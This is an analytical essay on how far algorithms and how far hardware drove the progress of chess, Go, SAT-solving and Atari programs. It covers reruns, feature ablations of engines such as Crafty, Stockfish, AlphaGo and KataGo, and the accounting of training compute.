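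By 2016, the debate was about whether modern software suits slow computers. Hyatt said that faster hardware had made ideas practical that needed too much computation in 1995. A programmer known as syzygy answered that developers now tune engines in games lasting seconds. Such a game on a fast machine involves about as much computation as a tournament game on a machine 100 times slower, so the developers were unintentionally tuning for old computers too. Hyatt replied that nobody looks for ideas to remove at those speeds. Petersen's match and the game results from the modem support syzygy, at least on whether modern engines still work well on slow machines. They don't rule out that someone writing specifically for those machines would do better.

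The dispute resumed in *The future of computer chess* (2025), with Zhukov's match from 2020 still the main evidence. The programmer Christopher Whittington accused syzygy of confusing better algorithms with software that large memories had made possible, and suggested restricting Stockfish's tables to 64 kilobytes. syzygy replied that PCs in 2005 already had far more memory than this, and that the version of Stockfish in the match would have run well on one. But syzygy agreed that hardware had enabled the improvements, by allowing programmers to test changes in huge numbers of games and to work together over the internet. Newer hardware can therefore be necessary for discovering an algorithm that also runs well on older machines.

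### The same experiment with SAT solvers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, filled in all four combinations of old and new software and hardware for a problem outside games. A SAT solver looks for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, or proves that there are none. The researchers took three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, and ran them on a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 and a Xeon machine from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems. On average, they solved this many:

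| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Old solvers** | 53 | 80 |
| **New solvers** | 94 | 191 |

Fichte and colleagues compared new solvers on the old machine with old solvers on the new one, and concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. But the largest effect was the interaction between the two. New software alone added 41 solved problems and new hardware alone added 27, while both together added 138, which is 70 more than the sum of the separate gains. Software therefore accounts for 30% of the total gain if it is added first and 80% if it is added second, an average of 55%. These percentages depend on the choice of problems, and the new solvers on the new machine solved almost all the problems in the set.

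Some solvers gained much more from the new machine than others. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old machine and 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, which had won the 2019 SAT Race, solved the most problems on the new machine, 195, but only 77 on the old one, fewer than either of the other two modern solvers. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but suspected that the causes were its data structures, its policies for learning and restarting, and strong tuning towards modern hardware. They also decided against an open call to repeat the experiment with other solvers, because developers would probably optimise their modern programs for the old machine, putting the old solvers at an unfair disadvantage.

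## Removing one idea at a time

Reruns compare whole programs, so they don't show which of the many changes between an old engine and a new one produced the gain. An ablation tests a single change by switching off or replacing one component of an engine, then having the altered version play on the same machine with the same thinking time. The drop in rating is the component's value to that engine under those conditions.

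A feature's value also depends on what else the engine contains. Suppose an engine has two features, A and B, and a tester rates it with both, with each alone, and with neither. These ratings are invented.

| | A and B overlap | A and B reinforce each other |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 2500 | 2500 |
| A only | 2600 | 2520 |
| B only | 2600 | 2510 |
| Both | 2640 | 2640 |

In both columns, A and B together add 140 points. In the first, they might be two ways of skipping hopeless moves. Once one has skipped a move, the other can't save any more work on it. Removing either one alone therefore loses only 40 points, and the two losses add up to 80, which is 60 less than the pair adds. In the second column, A might be a rule for searching later moves less deeply, and B a routine that puts the best moves first. A is risky without B, because good moves may then come late in the order. Removing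 A loses 130 points and removing B loses 120, so the losses add up to 250, which is 110 more than the pair adds.

Testing every combination of two features takes four versions of the program, but with twenty features it takes more than a million. Testers therefore usually remove one feature at a time and don't test the other combinations.

### Null-move pruning and late-move reductions

Hyatt did test all four on/off combinations of Crafty's two best-known ways of cutting the search short, null-move pruning and late-move reductions. The programmer Charles Roberson asked for the test in 2008, in *Hardware vs Software*. Hyatt repeated it with a newer Crafty in 2010, in *value of LMR and null-move*.

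| Feature removed | Loss in Crafty 22.9 (2008) | Loss in Crafty 23.3 (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Null-move pruning | about 40 | 61 |
| Late-move reductions | about 40 | 117 |
| Both | about 120 | 246 |

Each version played about 60,000 games. In 2008 each side had ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. Hyatt did not give a time control with the 2010 results.

The gains from null-move pruning and late-move reductions overlap. In 2010, adding null-move pruning alone to a version of Crafty with neither feature gained 130 points, and adding late-move reductions alone gained 185. Adding both gained 246, less than the sum of 315. Averaging each feature's gain when added first and when added second gives about 95 points for null-move pruning and 151 for late-move reductions. Late-move reductions also added far more in 2010 than they had two years earlier. Hyatt had changed that part of the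 code quite a bit in the meantime, but could not fully explain the increase.

Hyatt took the 2008 result as evidence for hardware. He argued that the two techniques were the biggest search improvements of the past 15 years, yet together they had added only 120 points. Crafty's speed had risen from 75,000 nodes a second to 10 million, a factor of 133 (Hyatt mistakenly said about 24). At 70 points per doubling, that increase would be worth almost 500 points. Miguel, another participant in the thread, objected that software includes more than two techniques, and that Hyatt should compare the Crafty of 1996 with the Crafty of 2008.

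When Hyatt later made such a comparison, the newer version led by 360 points. Hyatt had used null-move pruning since 1989, so it probably contributed little to this lead. Late-move reductions could account for 117 to 185 points, about a third to a half of the lead. The rest must have come from changes that neither ablation tested.

Tests on other engines gave a wide range of values:

| Engine | Removed | Time per side | Loss |
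|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 1.8 | Late-move reductions | 1 minute + 1 second per move | 44 |
| Stockfish 1.8 | Late-move reductions | 10 minutes + 10 seconds | 61 |
| Stockfish 1.8, against itself | Late-move reductions | 5 minutes, on four cores | about 107 |
| Ippo, against itself | Both | 6 seconds + 0.1 second | 130 |
| Ippo, against itself | Both | 15 seconds + 0.25 second | 146 |
| Ippo, against itself | Both | 1 minute + 1 second | 200 |
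| Ippo, against itself | Both | 4 minutes + 4 seconds | 242 |

Hyatt ran the one-minute test with about 20,500 games per version, mostly against other engines. One participant suggested that Stockfish lost so much less than Crafty because its futility pruning was already skipping many of the moves that the reductions would have affected. Another pointed out that removing the reductions makes the search tree grow faster, so other settings, such as time management, need retuning. Removing a feature without retuning therefore tends to weaken an engine more than developing it without that feature would have.

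The Ippo results come from Milos Stanisavljevic. As the thinking time grew 40-fold, or 5.3 doublings, the loss grew by 112 points, so the full engine gained about 21 points more from each doubling than the reduced one. For these two ideas, software and hardware interacted.

It is unclear how general this pattern is. Hyatt objected that matches between two versions of one engine exaggerate differences, although this alone would not make the difference grow with time. The Ippo figure for the longest games comes from only 500 games. In Crafty, Hyatt had seen no significant change in the value of late-move reductions between 10-second and 5-minute games, and had found that null-move pruning helped less at greater depth. Stockfish's increase from 44 to 61 points could be chance, since Hyatt's ten-minute test had only about 700 games per version. Schröder, who ran the five-minute match, thought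 longer games were needed to show the feature's real strength, but had played just 100.

In 1995 Hyatt tried a version of null-move pruning that cut the remaining search by two extra plies, and found that it hurt at depths of only four or five. Hyatt explained in *Hardware vs Software* that the remaining search was too shallow for the program to see forks and mate threats. Blass doubted that this was true of every program. If Hyatt was right, the idea helped only on machines fast enough to search more deeply, and a tester with a slow enough computer would have been correct to reject it.

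### Evaluation, tuning and parallel search

Hyatt also replaced Crafty's evaluation function with a plain count of material. In ten-second games, this lowered its rating by almost 400 points. Roberson had seen a drop of 500 after making the same change to another program, Telepath, and Blass had expected a drop of about 1,000. The exact figure for Crafty is uncertain because the reduced version scored only 9%, and at scores that low, a small error changes the rating a lot.

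The 400 points cover everything an evaluation function does beyond counting pieces, including its most basic rules. H. G. Muller, the author of the tiny engine micro-Max, replied that a few simple bonuses, such as those for central pieces and advanced pawns, recover a surprising amount. The test therefore gives little evidence of how much evaluation functions improved after 1995, when Crafty already had many of the usual terms.

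Nobody in these threads measured tuning separately. In *Hardware vs Software*, Hyatt described it as "an elo here, an elo there". 

Hyatt did not count tuning as software improvement, because it changes only a program's constants. Matthew Hull agreed, comparing a better-tuned engine to a synthesizer with its dials in a more pleasing position. Others answered that tuning is certainly not hardware. The definition matters a good deal because, according to Hyatt, many of Crafty's improvements came from tuning old ideas. Tuning makes a program play better on the same computer, so it counts as algorithmic progress when the question is what software can add to fixed hardware.

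Parallel search adds nothing on a machine with one core. In *harware vs software advances*, Dailey estimated that it adds about 100 points on four processors, which is untested but plausible. Schröder reckoned that four cores do about three times the work of one, which would add 111 points at 70 points per doubling. Removing parallel search from the code would lose this whole gain, but so would removing the extra cores, so the same points could be attributed to either software or hardware.

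### Stockfish, part by part

Stockfish's developers have tested their engine's search more systematically. VandeVondele (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121*, reported tests that disabled each feature in turn for 60,000 games. VandeVondele (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231*, updated the estimates, and bmc4 (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20211221-1247*, did so again. Both updates used 20,000 games per feature, with ten seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move. The developers wrote the results into the program's code as comments:

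| Feature | Loss, January 2020 | Loss, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Late-move reductions | 200 | 98 |
| Pruning at shallow depth | 200 | 98 |
| Singular extensions | 70 | 58 |
| Futility pruning | 50 | 25 |
| Null-move pruning | 40 | 22 |
| ProbCut | 10 | 4 |

Singular extensions search a move more deeply if it is much better than every alternative. The other features all save work by cutting parts of the search short.

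Most of the values halved in two years, during which Stockfish adopted NNUE, although the ideas stayed in the program. More frequent draws may explain part of the fall, but not why singular extensions kept most of their value while the others lost half. The value of futility pruning had risen from about 30 points in 2018 to 50 in 2020 with the same code but different margins, which VandeVondele attributed to changes elsewhere in the search. The value of an idea is therefore hard to separate from the value of tuning, even in principle.

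Many of the larger entries combine several smaller changes. The 2020 code lists eight adjustments to late-move reductions, worth between 2 and 30 points each and 75 in total. The error on each estimate was about 3 points, so the smallest adjustments are barely distinguishable from zero. A hundred changes that small could add 200 points to an engine without any one of them standing out in an ablation.

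### How NNUE works

The input to NNUE is a list of facts such as "there is a white knight on f3 and the white king is on g1". Each fact combines a piece, its square and the square of one king. There are about 41,000 possible facts for each king, but at most 30 are true at once, because a position has at most 30 pieces besides the two kings.

In *Stockfish NNUE*, the programmer Ronald de Man, who posts as syzygy, explains how the network uses these facts. Each possible fact has 256 learned weights. For each king, the engine adds the weights of the true facts to 256 constants and stores the 256 totals in an accumulator. Further small layers turn the 512 totals for the two kings into a score.

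If the knight moves from f3 to e5, one fact about each king stops being true and another becomes true. The engine subtracts the old weights and adds the new ones, instead of adding up all 30 sets again. A king move takes more computation, because every fact about that king includes its square, so the engine has to rebuild that half of the accumulator.

The network also uses small whole numbers, which processors can handle in groups. The accumulator holds 16-bit numbers, and the next step reduces them to 8 bits. A processor with AVX2 vector instructions works on 256 bits at a time, so it can update 16 of the accumulator's numbers in one instruction and add all 256 weights of a fact in 16.

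In the match that introduced NNUE in 2020, the new version of Stockfish was 93 points stronger than the old one. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of 73 points per doubling of compute in another match, so the improvement equals 1.3 doublings, or about 2.4 times the compute. Both versions had the same time on the same machines, so for somebody with a modern computer the whole gain came from software.

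A programmer in 1995 could not have gotten most of the gain from a neural network like Stockfish 19's. Intel's first vector instructions for PCs appeared in 1997 and handled only four 16-bit numbers at a time. Training would have been a bigger obstacle. Crafty searched 30,000 nodes a second on a Pentium in 1995. If scoring one training position takes a search of 10,000 nodes, that PC could have scored about 95 million positions a year. Scoring a billion positions would have taken about a decade, and scoring the hundreds of billions used to train Stockfish 19's network would have taken thousands of years.

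Thorsten Czub argued in *The future of computer chess* that NNUE was a side effect of Leela's use of graphics processors, since engine programmers had written evaluations by hand until then. John Kominek added that Stockfish's developers effectively use a supercomputer to build a program for desktops and phones, and thought that nobody could fully work out which advance had caused which. That seems right as history, but narrower questions have clearer answers. NNUE counts as algorithmic progress when measuring how much better new software plays on today's computers, but it would have been mostly unavailable to programmers working with the computers of 1995.

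### AlphaGo's parts and processors

AlphaGo had three main components besides its tree search. A policy network suggested moves, a value network predicted the winner, and rollouts (another name for playouts) gave a second estimate of who would win. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of AlphaGo with various combinations of these components removed. Every version ran on one machine with 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors, and had five seconds per move.

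| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Complete | 2890 |
| Without the value network | 2416 |
| Without rollouts | 2177 |
| Without the policy network | 2077 |
| Without the policy and value networks | 1457 |
| Without the policy network and rollouts | 1655 |

Removing one component at a time, the program loses 474 points without the value network, 713 without rollouts and 813 without the policy network, which was replaced by simpler move probabilities. How much a component adds depends on which others are present. When the program already has the value network, rollouts add 422 points without the policy network and 713 with it, so rollouts and the policy network reinforce each other. The value and policy networks overlap, because adding the value network to a program with rollouts gains 620 points without the policy network but only 474 with it.

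The same paper gives the complete program's strength on different machines, with two seconds per move:

| Graphics processors | Ordinary processors | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2738 |
| 8 | 48 | 2890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2937 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3168 |

Going from one graphics processor to eight added 709 points, about as much as rollouts did. Going from 8 to 280 added 278, less than any of the three components did. AlphaGo's networks needed a certain amount of hardware to be useful, and beyond that point more hardware helped far less. These two tables can support either side, depending on which machine the comparison starts from.

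*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared four network designs for AlphaGo Zero, all trained on the same games and given the same thinking time. Residual connections, which let information bypass some of a network's layers, added over 600 Elo points. Using one network for both moves and evaluations, instead of two, added about another 600. The residual networks had many more layers and took more compute to train, so some of the first 600 points may be due to size.

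### Playing without search

A network can also choose moves without any search. In Go, removing search lowered AlphaGo Zero's rating by more than 2,000 points, from 5185 to 3055.

In chess, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss et al., 2024) trained networks to predict Stockfish's scores. The largest, with 270 million parameters (learned numbers), was called grandmaster-level because it reached 2895 in blitz games against people on the website Lichess. It was rated only 2299 against bots on the same site. It also got 2299 in a tournament between programs, where Leela's policy network got 2292 without search. With a search of 400 simulations per move, Leela reached 2858, a gain of 566 points over 8.6 doublings of the simulation count, or about 65 per doubling.

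A larger network can substitute for some of this search. Increasing Ruoss and colleagues' network from 9 million to 270 million parameters (4.9 doublings) raised its rating by 274 points, or 56 per doubling. But a larger network is evidently not always stronger. *CHSM8* (2026), which tested the same networks against Stockfish, rated the 270-million-parameter network at 2505 and a smaller one, with 136 million parameters, at 2584.

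*CHSM8* also gives a case where better learning made up for a lack of search. The engine ChessLFM gained about 310 points from searching, but took 30 times as long per move. Two networks trained on games beat ChessLFM with search by 50 to 70 points without searching themselves, although ChessLFM with search had the higher rating when they all played Stockfish.

Later networks can capture a lot in a single evaluation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that recognises fortresses, which are positions the weaker side can hold indefinitely. Search is poor at recognising them because looking further ahead never reaches the end of the defence. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that Leela's BT4 network, playing without search, won all five games against a human rated above 2100. Five games against a strong amateur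 are weak evidence of grandmaster strength, but the result agrees with the other tests.

Learned evaluation can replace enough search for a program to beat nearly all human players, but not enough for it to match the best engines. It also moves much of the search into training. Ruoss and colleagues' network, for example, learned from about 15 billion scores that Stockfish had calculated by searching.

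### A few large ideas or many small ones

In Go, a few large ideas account for much of the recent progress. Each of AlphaGo's components was worth hundreds of Elo points, and so were the changes to AlphaGo Zero's network. These figures are not directly comparable with those for chess, but no single idea in the chess ablations since 2008 stands out as clearly.

Late-move reductions and null-move pruning were already standard in 2008, according to Hyatt. The top rating on CCRL's list still rose by 456 points over the next nine years, before NNUE. Crafty gained 161 points between versions 23.0 and 23.3, and even without late-move reductions, version 23.3 was 44 points stronger than 23.0 was with them. Stockfish announced a gain of up to 50 points for version 16 over version 15, and version 17 gained up to another 46. Together, these two ordinary releases added about as much as NNUE had in 2020.

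In the Rebel reruns, software contributed 688 to 941 points over 25 years, depending on the method of counting. Late-move reductions added 117 to 185 points, NNUE 93 and singular extensions 58 to 70, for a sum of about 270 to 350. That would be roughly 30% to 50% of software's contribution, with the rest coming from smaller changes and tuning. The sum is only a rough guide because it combines results from different engines and time controls and ignores overlap between the ideas. It also depends on what counts as one idea. Counting Stockfish's shallow pruning as one idea would add another 98 to 200 points, but it consists of several rules, most worth 25 points or less.

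## The computing power needed to train a player

The matches so far controlled how much compute each engine used while playing, but they did not account for the compute used to train programs that learn. A network that needs little compute to play can need a great deal to train. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, estimates that AlphaZero's main training run for Go took about 41 chip-years, so the four chips it played on would have needed about ten years to do the same work.

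Most of that compute goes into the games AlphaZero plays against itself, since it searches hundreds of positions before each move. The network then learns to predict the results of the games and the moves the search favored. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the self-play games as by far the most compute-intensive part of training.

Figures in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* show that producing training games can take several hundred times as much compute as learning from them. The paper's largest network learned from 500 million games played by an earlier version of Leela. At about 200 positions per game and 600 nodes per move, those games took around 60 trillion network evaluations. The new network then trained on only about 15 billion positions. Each of these took more compute than an evaluation during play, because learning from a position takes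 about three times the work of evaluating it and the new network was more than twice as large as the one that played the games. This offset only a small part of the difference in numbers. Counting only the eight graphics processors (GPUs) that trained the new network would therefore leave out nearly all the compute.

### Charging training to games

A simple rule is to divide the training compute equally among all the games the finished program plays. If training takes T operations, a game takes p operations to play, and the program plays N games, the full cost per game is

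$$p + \frac{T}{N}.$$

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a chess network trained from random play in two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards, which cost $43.20 to rent. Braun estimates that training took about 100 billion searches, where one search is a single pass down the tree that usually evaluates one new position. The training games averaged 104 plies, or 52 moves by each side. The network's ratings come from matches against Stockfish 13 at fixed node limits.

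| Searches per move | Rating | Searches per game | Games before play costs as much as training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one evaluation) | 1,658 | 52 evaluations | 1.9 billion |
| 100 | 2,456 | 5,200 | 19 million |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 52,000 | 1.9 million |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 520,000 | 190,000 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 5.2 million | 19,000 |

If the program plays only a 100-game match at its strongest setting, its training works out to a billion searches per game, about 190 times the computation needed to play the game. If it plays a million games instead, training works out to 100,000 searches per game, which adds 2% to the computation needed to play.

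The total of 100 billion is rough, since Braun multiplied the number of positions by an assumed 500 searches each. A smaller network did the early searches, so each took less computation than the later ones. The total covers only one successful run, not the earlier training campaigns or the experiments from which Braun learned how to set it up.

The number of games to divide T by depends on the question. Somebody who downloads a finished network needs computing power only to play. A team that wants to know whether it could have built the program on its own computers has to count all of T before the first game, however many games follow. Shared training data complicates the calculation. Monroe and colleagues trained their networks on games from an older Leela run instead of producing new ones. The computation used to produce those games should arguably be split among all the networks that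 learn from them, including future ones.

### The same strength from less training

A compute-equivalent gain can also measure progress in training, if it compares the training compute that two methods need to reach the same strength.

| Newer program | Older program | Saving | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (Go) | AlphaGo Zero | 8 times | Estimated operations |
| OpenAI Five Rerun | OpenAI Five | 5 times | Estimated operations |
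| KataGo | ELF OpenGo | About 50 times | Network evaluations, weighted by network size |
| KataGo | Leela Zero | About 10 times | The same, with some data filled in |

The top two rows come from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which is better known for finding that the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition fell 44-fold in seven years. The Go figure starts from an earlier OpenAI estimate that AlphaZero's whole training run took 4.4 times fewer operations than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so it reached the same level with about 8 times fewer operations (4.4 × 700,000/390,000). The factor of 4.4 depends on converting two large runs into operations, and any error in it changes the result by the same proportion. The second factor requires no hardware conversion,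 but it assumes that every step took the same amount of compute.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game between teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a single training run that lasted ten months. Whenever the developers changed the network's design or the game changed, they carried the trained network over using a method they called surgery. They later trained a new system, Rerun, from scratch on the final design and the final version of the game, and it reached the same skill with a fifth of the compute.

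The savings came partly from hindsight, because the Rerun team already knew which design worked. The original run also had to adapt to changes in the game's balance about every two weeks. Hernandez and Brown say these changes account for some of the computing power it used, though how much is hard to determine. The same table in their paper converts the savings into efficiency doubling times of four months for Go and 25 days for Dota, but they warn against comparing these with the trend in image recognition, since each reflects a short period of work by mostly one group.

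They also think their method misses the largest gains, because it can only measure gains made after some program has reached the level in question. They guess a scaled-up version of DQN, an earlier program for Atari games, could easily have needed a thousand times more compute than AlphaGo to play Go as well. Nobody has run that test, and the figure is only an illustration.

### KataGo's fiftyfold saving

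KataGo provides better evidence, since its developer, David Wu, published both the total reduction in computing power and a test of each technique. KataGo trained on about 27 V100 GPUs for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years, and became slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo. ELF OpenGo had used 2,000 V100s for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years, which is 53 times as much. Both used the same type of chip, so the figures can be compared without conversion.

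GPU-years, though, include time when badly written code leaves a GPU idle. Wu therefore also counted network evaluations, weighting each by the number of blocks in the network times the square of the number of channels, a rough measure of the arithmetic involved. KataGo began with 6 blocks and 96 channels and ended with 20 blocks and 256 channels, so by this measure an evaluation at the end took 24 times as much arithmetic as one at the start. For ELF, Wu estimated the number of evaluations from the average length of its games. This method also shows KataGo using about 50 times less computation than ELF.

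The comparison with Leela Zero, a volunteer project, is less certain. Wu had to fill gaps in its surviving training data, and bugs had slowed the first 10% to 15% of its run, which would make KataGo's saving look larger. Leela Zero also learned partly from games by ELF's networks, and leaving out their compute made the saving look smaller. Wu rated both programs at 1,600 searches per move, but Leela Zero's final network was twice as deep as KataGo's, so it used more compute to play. This probably also made the saving look too small, because training compute is comparable only when playing compute is the same.

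The reduction in computing power from AlphaZero's 41 chip-years would be about 30-fold only if one of Google's chips did as much work as one V100, which Wu doesn't assume.

To find out where the saving came from, Wu did shorter training runs of KataGo, each lasting about two days and leaving out one technique. The last column shows how much more training each reduced version needed than the full one to reach the same rating.

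| Technique removed | What it does | Elo lost | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playout cap randomization | Searches deeply on some moves and quickly on the rest, to finish more games | 87 | 1.37 times |
| Forced playouts and target pruning | Tries unlikely moves, then drops the failures from the training data | 53 | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | Passes information about the whole board to every part of it | 176 | 1.60 times |
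| Auxiliary policy target | Also predicts the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Ownership and score targets | Also predicts who will hold each point, and the final margin | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific features | Supplies facts such as which stones are open to capture | 161 | 1.55 times |

The ownership target helps because a game of Go has only one result, which doesn't show which part of the board decided it. When the network also predicts the owner of every point, its errors show where on the board its evaluation was wrong.

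The six factors multiply to 9.1. The two techniques that Wu classes as specific to Go account for a factor of 2.6, and the four general ones for 3.6. Multiplying the factors assumes that the techniques work independently, and earlier ablations of chess and Go programs give little reason to expect that. Even so, 9.1 is less than a fifth of 50. Wu suspects that several techniques would have helped more in longer runs, and that differences in infrastructure explain some of the rest. KataGo also saved compute by starting with a small network, but none of the ablations tested the effect of this.

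Fixing bugs also sped up training. *Updates and a New Run*, a blog post from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, reports that the 19-day run surpassed an earlier one-week run in just over three days, on slightly less hardware. The changes between the two runs were "major bugfixes and minor optimizations". They roughly halved the training time, which is more than any single technique in the table achieved.

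Even with these savings, the strongest Go programs took a lot of computing power to train. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's published run took 513 GPU-days, while its later, stronger networks took the equivalent of more than 15,000, or more than 29 times as much.

Comparing training costs in dollars can make the gains look larger. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) estimates that training DeepNash, a DeepMind program for the board game Stratego, would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices. Training the paper's own program, Ataraxos, cost less than $8,000. DeepNash's estimated cost is at least 375 times as high, but it ran on much older chips, and the estimate of its training time relies on one developer's memory. The difference in cost therefore reflects both better algorithms and any savings from newer chips.

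### Trading training for playing in Hex

Go and chess networks take too much computing power for anyone to train hundreds of them. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, therefore used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Hex has simple rules and works on a board of any size. Jones trained about 200 small AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Training them all took about 500 GPU-hours on one type of graphics card. Jones set the rating of perfect play to zero, using a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

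For each board size, Jones then took the best rating that any agent reached with a given amount of training compute. Between random and perfect play, this rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, or 150 per doubling. This slope was the same on every board, but larger boards needed more compute to reach the same rating. In the fitted curve, an extra row and column lowers the rating by 430 points and a tenfold increase in compute raises it by 510, so offsetting the larger board takes 10^(430/510), or 7 times as much training. Going from 3×3 to 9×9 takes about 118,000 times as much.

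Jones noticed that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the player with the highest number won. In that lottery, a tenfold advantage in compute is worth exactly 400 Elo points, a little less than the measured 500. Jones thinks the resemblance may be a coincidence.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found scaling in Connect Four and Pentago similar to the straight-line pattern in Hex. But all three games are small, and no network for Go has come close enough to perfect play to test the upper end of the curve.

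Jones also varied how much trained agents searched, from 1 to 512 nodes per move. On the 9×9 board, an agent trained with ten times as much compute could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth as much compute during play. Jones had expected that improving an agent would take much less compute during play than during training. One explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in every position that might come up.

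This exchange rate makes it possible to work out how much training is worth paying for. If playing compute per game falls 15-fold whenever training compute rises tenfold, then p is proportional to T^(−1.18). The total for N games, T + Np, is lowest when

$$T = 1.18\,Np.$$

The plan that needs the least total compute uses 54% of it for training and 46% for playing, regardless of the number of games. This split holds only until the agent searches a single node per move, because after that there is no search left for training to replace.

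The rate of 15 to 10 probably doesn't carry over to chess. In Braun's results, going from 100 to 1,000 searches added 469 points, but going from 10,000 to 100,000 added only 137. If better training added 100 points at every search budget, it would replace a 1.6-fold increase in search in the lower range and a 5.4-fold increase in the upper one. Better training can therefore replace a larger multiple of search in a program that already searches a lot.

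### Transformers in chess and Go

The gain from Leela's recent networks hardly depends on the amount of search. Older networks of the AlphaZero type are convolutional, so they combine information from neighbouring squares, layer by layer. The newer networks are transformers, which let every square draw on every other in one step. This suits chess because bishops and rooks can act across the whole board. Monroe and colleagues also let the network change which squares it connects as the position changes.

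This transformer was compared with a convolutional network of about the same size, each running inside Leela with the same time on the same graphics cards. Over 2,000 games at each of three time limits, the transformer was 112, 111 and 105 points stronger, with the smallest gain at the longest limit. Each gain is more than twice what Stockfish gained in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17. Versions of Leela with transformers have beaten Stockfish in online tournaments, but the two engines use different kinds of hardware in such events, so the results are weak evidence about compute.

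A small network from the 2024 paper was rated almost 500 points above AlphaZero's when both chose moves without search, and it used an eighth as many operations. A larger one outperformed Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-parameter network with about a thirtieth as many operations. Most of that reduction came from the way the programs choose a move. Ruoss and colleagues' program evaluates the position after every legal move, which takes about 20 evaluations by the paper's estimate, while the new one evaluates only the current position. When both evaluated every legal move, the new network was 86 points stronger and used 60% as many operations.

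All of these savings are in the compute used for playing, and they don't show that transformers need less compute to train from scratch. The closest test is a smaller one by Monroe and colleagues. With their new way of connecting squares, a network of 2.5 million parameters played as well as an ordinary transformer of 3.7 million, while using about 60% of the compute per evaluation. Both networks trained for the same number of steps, so the compute needed for the learning phase fell by a similar proportion. Generating the games they learned from took as much compute as before.

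Go programs are going through the same change. KataGo's training site announced the first official release with transformers in July 2026, calling them stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, and volunteers' computers began using them for self-play in August. By mid-September, the developers suspected that training problems were still limiting the new networks. The site's ratings compare networks at equal numbers of searches, which favours large, slow ones, so the site suggests correcting by 150 to 250 points for each doubling of speed. Since November 2020, volunteers have contributed 106 million training games, 25 times as many as in the 19-day run. Transformers have so far added to a very large amount of training, and nobody has published how much less they would have needed.

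Braun's chess program shows what can now be done on a small budget, but some of its savings come from engineering that wouldn't show up in a count of operations. Storing most of the network's numbers with 8 bits instead of 16 made evaluation up to 39% faster on the same cards. This saved time and money without reducing the number of evaluations or searches.

Another way to save computing power is to play fewer games and learn more from each. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) describes a program that trained from scratch for five months on seven older consumer cards. One card played the games and the other six trained the network, whereas an AlphaZero run usually devotes most of its hardware to playing games. The total is about 1,060 GPU-days, roughly double KataGo's 513, but on slower cards. Comparing the efficiency of the two methods would require adjusting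 for the difference between the cards and playing the programs against each other.

### Fewer frames, more computing

Research on video games has concentrated on this kind of saving. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, used published learning curves to find how many frames (single screen images) each Atari-playing program needed to reach a given score. Sample efficiency is one divided by that number. The standard was DQN, a DeepMind program that in 2015 learned each game from 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play.

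From 2015 to 2019, the number of training frames that the most efficient program needed to match DQN halved about every 11 months. Measured against three later programs, the halving times were 10, 15 and 18 months respectively. These figures need no adjustment for hardware, because the number of frames a program needs doesn't depend on the computer's speed. Researchers' goals did affect them, though. In most early papers, researchers aimed for high final scores. When others retuned an existing program called Rainbow to learn from little data, its sample efficiency rose more than tenfold without any new idea.

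Meanwhile, the most ambitious projects used more frames. The largest number per game rose 450-fold, from DQN's 200 million to 90 billion, which is about 48 years of play. The best median score doubled about every 12 months without a limit on frames and every 23 months with a limit of 200 million. Dorner interprets this to mean that roughly half of the progress came from more frames and half from better algorithms and more compute together.

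Training on fewer frames doesn't always take less compute. Total compute is the number of frames times the compute used on each, and an obvious way to need fewer frames is to train more on each one. The retuned Rainbow did this by updating its network more often, and Dorner cites a 32-fold increase in compute per frame. If that goes with a tenfold saving in frames, total compute more than triples. This can be worthwhile for a robot, which collects experience slowly and may break, but it makes little sense for a game that runs quickly on a computer. Dorner thinks most improvements before 2020 needed far less extra compute than the retuned Rainbow, partly because the DQN family kept its networks the same size.

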